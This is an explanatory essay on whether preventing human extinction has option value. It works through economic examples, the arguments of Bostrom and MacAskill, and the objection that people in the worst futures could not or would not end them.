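# Does the Reversibility of Extinction and of Survival Give Existential Risk Reduction an Option Value?

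## What option value is, and what it means to reverse extinction or survival

Nobody knows whether humanity's future will be good. Does the chance to decide later, when people may know more, give humanity a reason to survive now?

The question belongs to ethics and decision theory, and it comes up in the study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's whole future. Much of the case for reducing these risks assumes that future lives will usually be worth living, which some people doubt. A common reply, put forward by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, is that we should prevent extinction because survivors can still choose to stop or change course, whereas an extinct humanity cannot choose to return. This is called the option-value argument, and it borrows from economics, where option value has a precise meaning and fairly strict conditions.

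### Extinction, catastrophe and lock-in

*Extinction* here means the end of humanity and of any descendants who would carry on its civilisation, whether or not they belong to our species. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, pointed out that it need not be a catastrophe if humans evolved or redesigned themselves until they no longer fitted the biological definition of *Homo sapiens*.

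An *existential catastrophe*, in Bostrom's sense, is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity might survive but never reach the technology it could have had. It might reach that technology but use it badly in a way that could never be corrected, or use it well at first and then permanently ruin its prospects. Preventing extinction is therefore a different aim from preventing existential catastrophe, and the option-value argument concerns extinction. Bostrom's definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad, so premature extinction counts as one even on a theory of value that finds it relatively benign.

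A *bad future* is a future with humanity that is worse, all things considered, than one without it. People can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it is bad. For example, two people could foresee a future with a great deal of happiness and some extreme suffering, and only one of them might think it worth having. More futures count as bad on a *downside-focused view*, where preventing suffering or other disvalue matters far more than creating value. Someone who knows the facts may also be unsure whether a future is bad because of *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. In Bostrom's example, someone knows that an event will reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effect, but does not know whether the event is bad because they do not know whether biodiversity has value for its own sake.

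*Lock-in* is a state in which values, institutions or power are so fixed that later people cannot change them. One of Bostrom's cases, a stable global regime that blocks all further technological change, comes close to lock-in. Lock-in can preserve good arrangements as well as bad ones. It matters here because the option-value argument relies on later people's ability to change things.

### The widget factory

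Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), explained option value with an example. A firm can build a factory for $1,600. The factory will produce one widget a year for ever, starting in the year the firm builds it, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will change to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there permanently. The interest rate is 10%, so a dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 dollars today, and an income of one dollar a year for ever, starting next year, is worth 1/0.1 = $10 today.

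Siddiqui (2011), in *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture notes on energy finance, went through the sum. If the firm builds now, it pays $1,600 and sells a widget for $200. From next year it can expect $200 a year on average (half of $300 plus half of $100), and that income is worth 200/0.1 = $2,000 today. The investment is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = $600.

The figure is positive, so under the usual rule of cost-benefit analysis the firm should build. But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price goes up. In that case it pays $1,600 next year, which is 1,600/1.1 = $1,455 in today's money, and receives an income worth 300/0.1 = $3,000. If the price goes down, the factory would earn only $1,100 in next year's money against a cost of $1,600, so the firm builds nothing. Waiting is worth

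½ × (3,000 − 1,455) + ½ × 0 = about $773.

The option to wait is therefore worth about $773 − $600 = $173. As Siddiqui also put it, the firm would do as well with a $1,980 factory that it could build now or next year as with a $1,600 factory that it had to build now or never.

Splitting the sum by outcome makes it clearer where the $173 comes from.

| Price from next year | Build now | Wait, then decide |
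|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,600 | $1,545 |
| $100 | −$400 | $0 |
| Average | $600 | $773 |

If the price rises, waiting costs the firm about $55, because it misses a sale and saves only a year's interest on the building cost. If the price falls, waiting saves it $400, so the gain comes entirely from the bad outcome. Siddiqui's notes call this the "bad news principle", citing work by Bernanke from 1983. Whether the firm should wait depends on how far the price might fall, not on how far it might rise. Similarly, the option value of survival lies in the chance of getting out of a bad future. A wonderful future would strengthen the overall case for surviving, but it would not add to the option value.

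### When waiting is valuable

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) quotes the economist Anthony Fisher's three conditions for an option value: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty as time passes, and at least one irreversible alternative. Changing the factory example shows why all three are necessary.

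Suppose everyone knows that the price will stay at $200. Waiting then postpones a gain of $600 by a year, which reduces it to $545. The result is the same if the price will move but the firm must commit before finding out which way. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. Finally, suppose the firm can return the factory next year for a full refund. Building at once is then worth about $827, more than waiting, because the firm collects this year's $200 and can still hand the factory back if the price falls.

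In the argument about humanity, extinction corresponds to building the factory and survival to waiting. The uncertainty is whether the future will be bad, and the new information is whatever later generations learn about the facts and ethics. Waiting has a downside here too, since people may have to live through part of a bad future before anyone can end it or make it good.

### Three meanings of "option value"

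Writers often use the term "option value" without defining it, according to *Option value*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The oldest meaning comes from Weisbrod's *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods* (1964), which deals with services such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit. People may pay to keep such a service available even though they are unlikely to use it. Later research traced this premium to risk aversion, according to Graham-Tomasi's *Quasi-Option Value* (1993). Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, described a different value that does not depend on risk aversion. They considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land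 is worth in its natural state. Their *quasi-option value* is the difference between the value of preserving the land if one expects to learn more and its value if one does not. Dixit and Pindyck's *real option value* is the best a firm can do if it may wait and learn, minus the best it can do if it must build now or never.

Real option value and quasi-option value are easy to confuse. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) argued that they were equivalent, but Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), building on a 2005 correction by Mensink and Requate, showed that they differ. The factory has a real option value of $173. Its quasi-option value is about $227, the difference between waiting and learning, worth $772.7, and waiting without learning, worth $545.5. The quasi-option value is higher because it measures only what the learning is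 worth to a firm that waits, and leaves out the roughly $55 cost of the delay.

From here on, option value means the extra expected value an act has because it lets us decide again later with better information. This is essentially quasi-option value. Survival has it because it leaves a later choice open, and it does not require anyone to be risk-averse.

An option value in this sense can be positive even when waiting is the wrong decision. Under Traeger's rule, acting now is best whenever its net value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without learning anything. Suppose a firm's widgets start at a price of $260, which will then change to $390 or $130. Building now is worth $1,260, waiting and learning is worth $1,222.7, and waiting without learning is worth $1,145.5. The quasi-option value is the difference between the last two, about $77, but the firm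 should still build immediately because that is worth more than waiting and learning. Siddiqui put the starting price above which building immediately is better at about $249.

The quasi-option value can never be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn. So the claim that survival has some option value is weak on its own. Someone with a downside-focused view could accept it and still think that extinction has the higher expected value, if bad futures seemed likely enough or terrible enough. Whether survival is better depends on how large the option value is compared with everything else at stake.

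### What "irreversible" means

Sunstein argued that people who call an environmental loss irreversible may have either of two ideas in mind. One is the economic idea behind option value, that it is worth paying something to stay flexible while knowledge improves. The other is that the loss destroys something unique. When a species of tiger or elephant dies out, Sunstein wrote, people object to losing something that has no real substitute and that they value differently from money. This does not make the species infinitely valuable, and people still trade such goods against others.

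Many people would say the same of humanity. Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the human future as a vast shared project that deserves loyalty. That may be a good reason to prevent extinction, but it is not an option value. It would still apply if we already knew everything we would ever know and nobody had any decisions left to make, whereas an option value would then be zero. A widget factory can also have an option value without being unique. Uniqueness belongs in the estimate of how bad extinction would be, and including it in the option value as well would count it twice.

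Few things are strictly reversible or irreversible, even in the economic sense. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treated reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how much of an act's effect would remain if we came to regret it. Sunstein likewise suggested that the real question is often how much it would cost to reverse something. A developed area can often be restored at some expense, but nobody can bring back people killed by air pollution.

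The factory example shows how partial reversibility affects the advantage of waiting. Suppose the firm builds now and can resell the factory next year for less than it paid. After a fall in price, the factory is still worth $1,100 to the firm, so the firm would not sell for less than that, and a lower resale price leaves the full $173 advantage of waiting intact. At a resale price of $1,300, the advantage drops to about $82. At $1,480 it disappears, even though the firm would still lose money on the resale. The case for waiting can therefore disappear when an act is only partly reversible, while a small chance of partial recovery may not weaken it at all.

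### Reversal by choice and reversal by chance

MichaelA distinguished between an effect fading by itself and people acting to undo it. For example, campaigners may bring an issue to politicians' attention and later regret it. The issue may drop off the agenda once they stop campaigning, or they may go back to the politicians and explain why they changed their minds. Fading is useful to these campaigners because they can stop if they learn that the campaign was a mistake and carry on otherwise.

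Graham-Tomasi defined an irreversible position as one whose future course the decision-maker can do nothing to alter. Such a position may still change on its own. For example, cleared land can return to forest at its own pace, whether or not anyone wants it to.

*Reversal by choice* means that extinction or survival is undone because someone has learned that it was the worse outcome. *Reversal by chance* means that events undo it regardless of which outcome was better.

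Survival would end by choice if a future population concluded, after long inquiry, that its civilisation did more harm than good, and agreed to have no more children. It could also end by chance, if a large enough asteroid struck the Earth. Bostrom considered extinction from such natural events extremely unlikely within a century, but the risk accumulates over much longer periods, and an asteroid is as likely to destroy a happy civilisation as a miserable one.

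Extinction might be reversed by chance if another intelligent species evolved on Earth. Bostrom thought this conceivable in the billion or so years that the planet may remain habitable, though "very far from certain". He added that such a species might lack the qualities we have reason to value, so even this would be a doubtful reversal. Reversal by choice would require something stranger, such as a later species or visitors from elsewhere studying what humans left behind, deciding that the world was worse without them, and recreating them from surviving genetic material.

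Only reversal by choice creates option value. A fire can end an investment in a widget factory, but it is as likely to do so when widgets sell for $300 as when they sell for $100, so the possibility of fire adds nothing to what a firm would pay for the factory. Chance events affect how long a good or bad future lasts, so they belong in an estimate of what survival is worth, but they do not make a bad future more likely to end than a good one.

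The *reversal probability* of an outcome is the chance that it is undone. Option value depends on the chance that an outcome is undone given that it was the worse one. The overall probability that humanity will some day die out is a poor guide to this, because humanity could be almost certain to die out eventually and still have almost no ability to end a bad future on purpose.

Extinction and survival each have some probability of being reversed, and both probabilities could be low. Sunstein made a similar point about climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which favours early action, but money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which favours delay. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," he wrote. Survival could likewise be as permanent as extinction, even though it appears to leave options open. If it leads to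 a bad future that is locked in, the people living in that future may be unable to change it.

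## The argument that survival keeps open a choice that extinction closes

Bostrom reached the argument by asking what humanity should do while it does not know what to aim for, and MacAskill by asking how valuable it is to learn more about ethics. Bostrom was mainly thinking that people could later steer towards a better future, and MacAskill that they could later choose extinction.

### Bostrom on steering

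Bostrom thought that our present understanding of value might be confused, and that we might not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. He gave the example of a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was badly flawed. He argued that people this uncertain have strong reason to preserve and if possible improve "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly".

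He also set out what this would take. People would need more knowledge and better judgement to foresee where each option leads, and better global coordination, technology and resources to have more options. Their values would also have to remain uncorrupted, or they might no longer want to choose well.

Survival does not guarantee any of this, and Bostrom did not say that it does. He concluded that we must prevent any existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out. The rocket does better to burn fuel faster and reach space. Humanity likewise needs a path that leads somewhere safe, and lasting a little longer may not help.

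The claim that preventing *extinction* has great option value is therefore narrower than Bostrom's. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a philosophy master's thesis, restated his reasoning in terms of extinction to criticise it. It accepted that humanity must survive to have wise and powerful descendants, but pointed out that survival might also produce powerful descendants who are not wise.

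Bostrom discussed humanity choosing to end its existence only in a note. He wrote that humanity would ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" for the fairly unlikely case that it decided, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end was better than continuing. He added that this option might be beneficial only if people had first become wise enough not to use it by mistake.

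### MacAskill on stopping

MacAskill gave the option of stopping a much larger role. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, quoted in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, he wrote that if humanity continues to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", though he thought considerably reducing the population might be more realistic. If humanity goes extinct, it cannot bring itself back. He also argued that the stakes are very high because so many people could live in the future, and that, given past moral progress, we should expect to understand ethics better in a few centuries. He concluded that we should prevent extinction in the near term even if we think extinction would be a very good thing.

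He supported this with a simple model. Suppose humanity lasts another two million years, about as long as the median mammal species, with ten billion people living in each century. That makes 200 trillion future people. Someone is 80% confident that it is bad to create a new person and 20% confident that it is good, and thinks that each life counts for one unit either way. If humanity had to choose now, once and for all, extinction would be better by

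(0.8 − 0.2) × 200 trillion = 120 trillion units.

Now suppose people instead spend 300 years studying the question, become certain of the answer and act on it. Thirty billion people will live in the meantime.

| What people learn | Chance | Value of waiting, compared with extinction now | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lives are bad, so humanity stops | 80% | −30 billion | −24 billion |
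| New lives are good, so humanity continues | 20% | +200 trillion | +40 trillion |

The expected gain is more than 1,600 times the expected cost. This person thinks extinction is probably better but should still want to prevent it for now.

### The argument in steps

Combining the two versions gives the following argument.

1. *Present knowledge:* We do not know whether a future with humanity would be better or worse than one without it.
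2. *Later knowledge:* If humanity survives, later people will be better able to judge this.
3. *Extinction:* If humanity dies out, nobody can reverse that on learning that it was the worse outcome.
4. *Survival:* If humanity survives and later people learn that this was the worse outcome, they can stop or change course, and they will.
5. *Cost of waiting:* Whatever harm occurs before they decide is small compared with what depends on their decision.
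6. *Conclusion:* Survival therefore has a large option value, which gives even people who expect a bad future a reason to prevent extinction now.

The third premise does not establish the fourth, because survival could be nearly as irreversible as extinction. The fourth premise also contains two separate claims, that later people could end a bad future and that they would want to. Critics reply that the worst futures are the ones people could not or would not end.

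MacAskill later seemed less confident that survival keeps the choice open. In an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, he wrote that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely than extinction". He thought it could happen if advanced AI enforced institutions, perhaps under rulers it had made immortal. It could also happen if groups settled around different stars, where they might find it easy to defend what they held. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen replied that his gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much.

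If MacAskill is right, people have to work to keep their options open. He has developed this idea at Forethought, a research organisation. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), written about the transition to AI far more capable than humans, describes a halfway stage from which society could reach a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is, much as a teenager who does not know what to do in life can still get a good education. The proposed features include keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making people more able and willing to reflect on their values. The section on keeping options open in Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures* covers preventing autocracy, governing space and making explicitly temporary commitments. These proposals are closer to Bostrom's conditions than to the claim that survivors always have the option to stop.

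### What the argument offers a pessimist

Mogensen (2023) explained in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people have very different reasons for disagreeing about whether humanity should continue. Some philosophers want there to be more flourishing lives, and others want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists. Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking the future would be worth it, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. David Benatar argued that it would be better if there were no more people, or any conscious life at all. Others were thinking of what humans do to the rest of nature. Paul Taylor, who held that all living things matter morally, remarked that the community of life would probably greet our extinction with a hearty "Good riddance!"

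The option-value argument appears to let optimists and pessimists about humanity's future agree on what to do without settling who is right. An optimist already has a reason to prevent extinction. A pessimist can prevent it too, expecting that later people will choose extinction if the pessimist turns out to be right.

In MacAskill's model, only someone almost completely certain of the pessimistic view would prefer extinction now to waiting. Waiting is better as long as the chance that new lives are good, multiplied by 200 trillion, is greater than the chance that they are bad, multiplied by 30 billion. The two are equal when the chance that new lives are good is about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. This figure is so low because 300 years is such a small part of two million.

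The model treats a life as equally important whichever view is correct. A downside-focused pessimist might object that a bad life is much worse than a good life is good. But at 80% confidence, the pessimist would have to count the badness about 1,700 times as heavily before 300 years of waiting did more harm than good. Still, there is no neutral way to choose this weight. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord warned in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that practical conclusions often depend on controversial assumptions about how to compare the stakes under different moral theories.

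The model also assumes that inquiry answers moral questions with certainty. MacAskill acknowledged that this is unrealistic but argued that certainty is not essential, because waiting a few centuries affects only about 0.02% of the lives in question, whereas the chance of our changing our moral view in that time might be 1% or more. The information must still be good enough to change what someone would do. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord gave the example of a foundation with $10 million to spend on either preventing malaria or improving the lives of hens. Its leader thinks there is a 1% chance that the hens' conditions matter morally, in which case helping them would do far more good. If the philosophical literature is right 90% of the time, consulting it is worth $2.3 million to her. At 75% it is worth about $299,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention whatever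 she read.

The same calculation for extinction shows that a credence as small as one in 6,700 is enough to justify waiting only if later people can learn the truth very reliably. Suppose that 300 years of inquiry gives the right answer 90% of the time. Someone who began 80% confident in the pessimistic view would then be about 69% confident in the optimistic view after an optimistic verdict, and the expected gain from waiting would fall by half, to 20 trillion. If inquiry is right only 80% of the time, the gain disappears, because an optimistic verdict would leave this person 50% confident in each view. For someone who begins with 1% confidence in the optimistic view, waiting has an expected gain only if inquiry is more than 99% reliable.

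Pessimists must also be willing to weigh moral views by their probability. Some philosophers think a person should follow the moral theory they find most plausible, in which case our 80% pessimist would ignore the other 20%. Even people who accept the weighing may not want to apply it to tiny probabilities. *Moral Uncertainty* warns of "fanaticism", where a very small credence in a view with enormous stakes determines what someone should do. In the discussion with Tremlett, MacAskill himself found it problematic to give up a guaranteed good future for a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a good future twenty times the size. The worry about fanaticism applies to a pessimist who relies on the threshold of one in 6,700, but not to one with a credence as high as 20%.

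According to MacAskill, someone who doubts that there are moral truths can still accept the argument. People can be mistaken about what they would want if they were fully rational, so they can learn something important by reflecting on it. The argument cannot persuade someone who is completely certain that Benatar is right, because that person expects to learn nothing relevant and so survival has no option value for them.

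These calculations all hold only if humanity will stop creating new lives if it learns that they are bad. If nobody could make it stop, the pessimist in MacAskill's example would face the original choice again, in which survival is worse than extinction by 120 trillion units.

### A patient's choice

In *The option value of life*, Burri (2021) made a similar argument for one person. Burri started from a standard account of why death is bad, on which dying harms someone if they would otherwise have had a better life. Burri then used the theory of investment to explain why a patient who expects a painful future may still have a self-interested reason to go on living, even though this account may seem to give them none.

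In Burri's example, a doctor diagnoses a patient with a progressive, incurable disease. There is a 90% chance that the patient's future will be full of pain and a 10% chance that it will be enjoyable and largely free of symptoms. The patient's life as a whole will have a value of 500 if it ends today, 400 if the future is painful and 600 if it is enjoyable. If the patient lives on, the expected value of the whole life is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600 = 420, which is 80 less than if it ends today.

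But this assumes that the patient must live on whatever happens. Suppose instead that the patient can find out how the disease will develop and then choose again, without losing anything by waiting. If the news is bad, the patient can still choose to die and have a life worth 500. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600 = 510, which is better than dying now. In investment terms, death is an irreversible disinvestment.

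Burri's conditions are like those for the widget factory. The patient must expect to learn something in time to reconsider, and waiting must not do too much harm. Waiting would lose its advantage if the patient first had to go through months of pain while doctors looked for the right combination of drugs, and those months reduced the value of the patient's life by more than 10 points.

The widget firm's gain from waiting came entirely from the possibility of bad news. Burri's model has a "good news principle", under which the patient's decision to wait depends on how good the best outcome might be but not on how bad the worst might be, since the patient can avoid the worst. This is consistent with the widget case, because good news about the disease is bad news for a decision to die. For humanity, the source of the option value depends on what someone would choose without learning more. If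 they would let humanity continue, the value lies in the chance of getting out of a bad future. If they would choose extinction, it lies in the chance of discovering that the future is good.

The good news principle holds only if the way out limits the loss. Burri described someone who has fallen in love with their best friend's partner and expects to betray the friend, which they believe would permanently ruin their life. This person could still die afterwards, but that would not undo the betrayal, so the way out gives little protection against what they fear.

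Another example is a coma patient who will probably never wake, or will wake with severe brain damage to a life not worth living, but who has a slim chance of a good recovery. The family must decide whether to begin life support. If the law forbids euthanasia for a patient who wakes to a life not worth living, nobody can correct a decision that turns out badly, and it may be better for the patient not to start life support. If euthanasia would be available, Burri argued, it is probably best to keep the patient alive, provided they are not in pain, even though the chance of recovery is the same.

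### One person and many

The patient who receives the diagnosis also makes the decision and lives with the result, whereas for humanity these would be different people. MacAskill's 30 billion people would live during the centuries of study, and most of them would die before anyone had an answer. Good years later can make up for a patient's painful months now because they belong to the same life, but the people who suffered while humanity was deciding would get nothing from a wonderful future. Many people with downside-focused views deny that happiness for some can make up for the extreme suffering of others, and on their view waiting could be much worse than it is in the model.

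The coma patient is a closer comparison because other people make the decision. However, the family is trying to do what is best for the patient, and a doctor can carry out their decision. In a bad future, the people with the power to end it might be the ones who benefit from it, and the victims might have no say, particularly if they were animals.

Ending humanity would also affect people who had not agreed to it. Humanity could die out voluntarily only if nearly everyone stopped having children, because a small group that continued could repopulate the Earth. Any faster method would mean killing people who wanted to live. That could be a terrible wrong even if it prevented a bad future, which is a reason not to rely on being able to choose extinction later. An asteroid that destroyed humanity today would also kill people, but without anyone deciding to kill them.

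The ability to end humanity can itself be dangerous. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* observes that if a few people could end humanity to prevent a bad future, a few people could also end it when the future looked overwhelmingly good. Bostrom likewise worried that humanity might acquire the means of collective euthanasia before the wisdom to use it. Requiring very wide agreement would make humanity safer, but it would also make it harder to escape a future that really was bad.

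Perhaps the most useful comparison is with a patient whose disease will destroy their ability to make decisions before the pain begins. This patient cannot rely on choosing again later, so waiting lacks the advantage it had in Burri's example. Humanity would be in a similar position if its values became corrupted or a few rulers gained permanent control before anyone recognised that the future was bad. Unlike the patient, who could leave instructions with a relative or a doctor, humanity has nobody outside itself to carry out its wishes.

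## The objection that the choice is missing in the futures that most need it

MacAskill's pessimist can wait because humanity will stop creating new lives if it learns that they are bad. The main objection to the option-value argument is that people in the worst futures would be the least likely to stop, because whatever made their future so bad would also keep them from ending it.

The widget factory example illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the firm waits a year and learns the new price as before, but must build if the price has fallen. Waiting is then worth about $545 instead of $773, the same as if the firm had learned nothing. The firm can still choose freely in the half of cases where the price rises, but it would have built in those cases anyway.

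MacAskill himself, with Greaves and other colleagues, has asked how likely it is that we would now be happy to defer to the people who will make the decision. The question appears in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019), a plan for a research institute at Oxford. The institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) still lists how far to defer to future agents or preserve option value among its open questions.

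### A high threshold

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, set out the objection in most detail. They considered whether to settle space, because nearly all the sentient beings who might ever exist would live in futures where that happens. By "option value" they meant only the value of later people being able to decide against settlement or further settlement. This option differs from MacAskill's option of dying out, but both require people to recognise that carrying on would do more harm than good and then decide against it.

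They agreed that in many futures we should want our descendants to decide. Moral views have changed a great deal, and people at each stage tend to think their own are obviously correct. Later generations will probably have more time to reflect, better science and better forecasts. Our descendants would not need to share our values exactly. If we cared about only one thing, and they cared equally about that and two others, their greater knowledge might still let them produce more of it than we would.

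However, to call off the settlement of space, our descendants would need good enough values to object to a bad future and enough understanding to see it coming. They would have to act on moral grounds despite strong economic incentives to go ahead. They would also have to coordinate so well that no group began settling space alone. Even if almost everyone agreed that settlement would be a disaster, one company could launch anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that our descendants would have to pass a threshold in all of these respects, and that it might be quite high.

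People who passed the threshold would probably have settled space in a fairly good way. Most of the expected harm comes from futures where indifferent or malicious agents hold power, and those agents would make worse decisions than we could make now. The option therefore "doesn't help in the cases where it is most needed".

### Where bad futures come from

This reasoning depends on what makes futures bad. If bad futures could befall any society, wise or unwise, wise societies would often have something to escape from. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that most of the harm would come from agents who did not care about it. Powerful agents might want a great many things. Most of these have nothing to do with what we value, and very few are its exact opposite. Great harm is therefore more likely to be a side effect, as in factory farming, where people want meat and do not set out to hurt animals.

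History gives this some support, though not all large-scale suffering has been a side effect. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) listed hatred of outsiders and sadism among the causes of such suffering, along with competition, failures of coordination, indifference and conflict. None of these makes people likely to end a bad future. Sadists want the suffering, indifferent people do not mind it, and competitors may regret it but be unable to stop while their rivals continue.

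Bad news gives the widget firm a reason to act because the firm bears its own losses. Powerful people who lose nothing in a bad future have no reason to act, however much they know, unless they care about its victims.

The objection is weaker when the problem is ignorance, since well-meaning people can do great harm without knowing it. Gloor worried that people might build into an advanced AI system a definition of suffering that leaves out minds they would have cared about after more thought, such as simple digital minds comparable to insects. If they discovered the mistake while they could still correct it, they would want to change their bad future, but probably by treating those minds better rather than by ending civilisation. Factory farming is a reason to doubt that knowledge would be enough. Many people already care about animals, yet meat consumption per person has been rising for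 more than fifty years, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz noted.

### Advice that applies only where it is least needed

Gloor was responding to people who had argued that preventing extinction should be a top priority even for someone with only a 1–20% credence in upside-focused views, which in practice give most weight to creating a very good future. Their reasoning was that survivors could work out which view was right. If it was a downside-focused one, they could decide not to settle space, or to do so with extreme care.

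Gloor objected that people who took this advice would act on downside-focused ethics in "precisely the one instance where it is least needed, and never otherwise". They would work on preventing extinction now and leave the prevention of extreme suffering to their descendants. Those descendants would take up the task only if they were thoughtful, altruistic and willing to change their minds, and such people would already have avoided most bad futures. If the descendants lacked these qualities, nobody would ever do the work.

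This adds a drawback of waiting that does not appear in MacAskill's model, where waiting only harms the people who live in the meantime. Gloor expected most future suffering to come from things going wrong by accident and passing a point of no return before compassionate people had control. If so, we may be better able to prevent that suffering than anyone later, and we lose that chance by waiting.

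How much this objection matters depends on how likely a well-run future is. Gloor estimated that humanity or its successors were about 40 times more likely to settle space with much less happy results than to reach a near-ideal future. This is a personal estimate, and a future much less happy than the ideal could still be good. But anyone who roughly agrees with it should not assume that the people deciding later will be careful philosophers.

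### Ability and motivation

In the master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, the source of the excerpt discussed earlier, Rozendal (2019) accepted that the future is uncertain and extinction mostly irreversible, which usually indicates a large option value. But option value also depends on how far people will be able to base their choices on what they learn, and Rozendal thought this was the weakest part of the argument.

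Rozendal divided the possible future versions of humanity by whether they would be *able* to change course significantly and whether they would be *motivated* to do so if the future looked bad. Being able to change course means having enough control over the physical world and being able to coordinate. The four combinations work out roughly as follows.

| | Motivated | Not motivated |
|---|---|---|
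| **Able** | Option value, but the future is probably good already | No option value: people have the power but do not use it wisely |
| **Unable** | No option value: people want to change course but cannot | No option value: people have neither the power nor the will |

People have a real option only if they are both able and motivated to use it, and such people would have been wise, powerful and coordinated enough to avoid most of the futures we worry about. Rozendal allowed for some "fringe cases" in which they still had good reason to think that extinction would be better. Extinction would be their highest priority only if they could not significantly improve the future in any other way, which would be surprising for people so capable.

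Oswald-Drummond (2023) made the same point more briefly in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, arguing that the inhabitants of a dystopia are very unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully and agree to stop existing. "If they did," Oswald-Drummond asked, "why would these worlds be so dystopian?" Oswald-Drummond did not expect people to reflect and coordinate that well even in fairly good futures, but did not think the objection depended on this.

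These four statements of the argument are not independent support for it. Rozendal learned it from people at the Effective Altruism Foundation and cited Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and Oswald-Drummond's post is largely quotations from earlier writers, including Gloor. None of these writers had observed how a civilisation behaves when it discovers that its future is bad. Their argument depends on the claim that ending a bad future takes mostly the same qualities as avoiding one.

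### A worked example

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrated the objection with invented numbers. Someone is unsure which moral view they would hold after ideal reflection. They give equal chances to a downside-focused view and a "balanced" view, which also values creating good things. They also think indifferent actors and good actors are equally likely to control the future. The good actors have exactly the values this person would have after reflection, and the indifferent actors' values are unrelated to those. If not settling space is worth zero, settling it is worth the following.

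| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Downside-focused view** | −100 | −10 |
| **Balanced view** | −5 | 100 |

Treating the two doubts as independent gives each case a one-in-four chance, so the expected value is

(−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −3.75.

If humanity had to commit now to settling space or dying out, this person would prefer extinction.

Now suppose that whoever is in control can call off the settlement. Good actors would do so if the downside-focused view was correct, which changes the −10 to 0. Indifferent actors would carry on under either view. The expected value becomes

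(−100 + 0 − 5 + 100) / 4 = −1.25.

The option is worth 2.5, but extinction still comes out ahead.

An option that worked in every case would turn all three negative numbers into zero, which would make the expected value 25 and the option worth 28.75. The option that people have is worth about 9% of that, because the good actors account for only −10 of the −115 that the negative numbers add up to.

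Changing the chance that good actors will be in control, and leaving everything else as it is, gives these results.

| Chance of good actors | Value of survival without the option | Value of the actual option | Value of an option that always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −42.75 | 0.5 | 47.75 |
| 50% | −3.75 | 2.5 | 28.75 |
| 90% | 35.25 | 4.5 | 9.75 |

The actual option, which does not always work, is worth least when survival looks worst. It changes which outcome is better only if the chance of good actors is between about 51% and 54%. Below that range, extinction is better even with the option, and above it, survival is better even without the option. If the option always worked, survival would be better as long as there was any chance of good actors.

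The numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on the value assigned to the good actors' future. If that value were −60 instead of −10 on the downside-focused view, the option would be worth 15 instead of 2.5. The objection is therefore strongest if good people would rarely create a future that is very bad by the standards of whichever moral view is correct.

In a model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the option was worth 0.07 when the 90% confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units. They gave this figure without the shape of the distribution or the assumed chance that later people would be able and willing to hold back, so it is hard to tell how much it depends on their assumptions.

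We can still roughly compare the reported option value of 0.07 with that of a perfect option, which would turn every negative outcome into zero. If the value of the future follows a normal distribution centred on zero, an interval of −0.9 to 0.9 implies a standard deviation of about 0.55, and a perfect option would raise the expected value from zero to about 0.22. If every value between −1 and 1 were instead equally likely, which gives the same interval, a perfect option would raise it to 0.25. The reported 0.07 is around 30% of either figure, a much larger share than the 9% in the table. But adding 0.07 would change the verdict only for someone who expected the future to be slightly worse than extinction.

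### Doubt about morality and doubt about power

Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought the option would be worth more to someone who expected their moral views to change considerably on reflection, or who expected later people to understand the facts much better. Letting future people decide also helps a lot if a person trusts them and is unsure whether a downside-focused view is correct, but it doesn't help at all if the person mainly doubts whether they will be altruistic.

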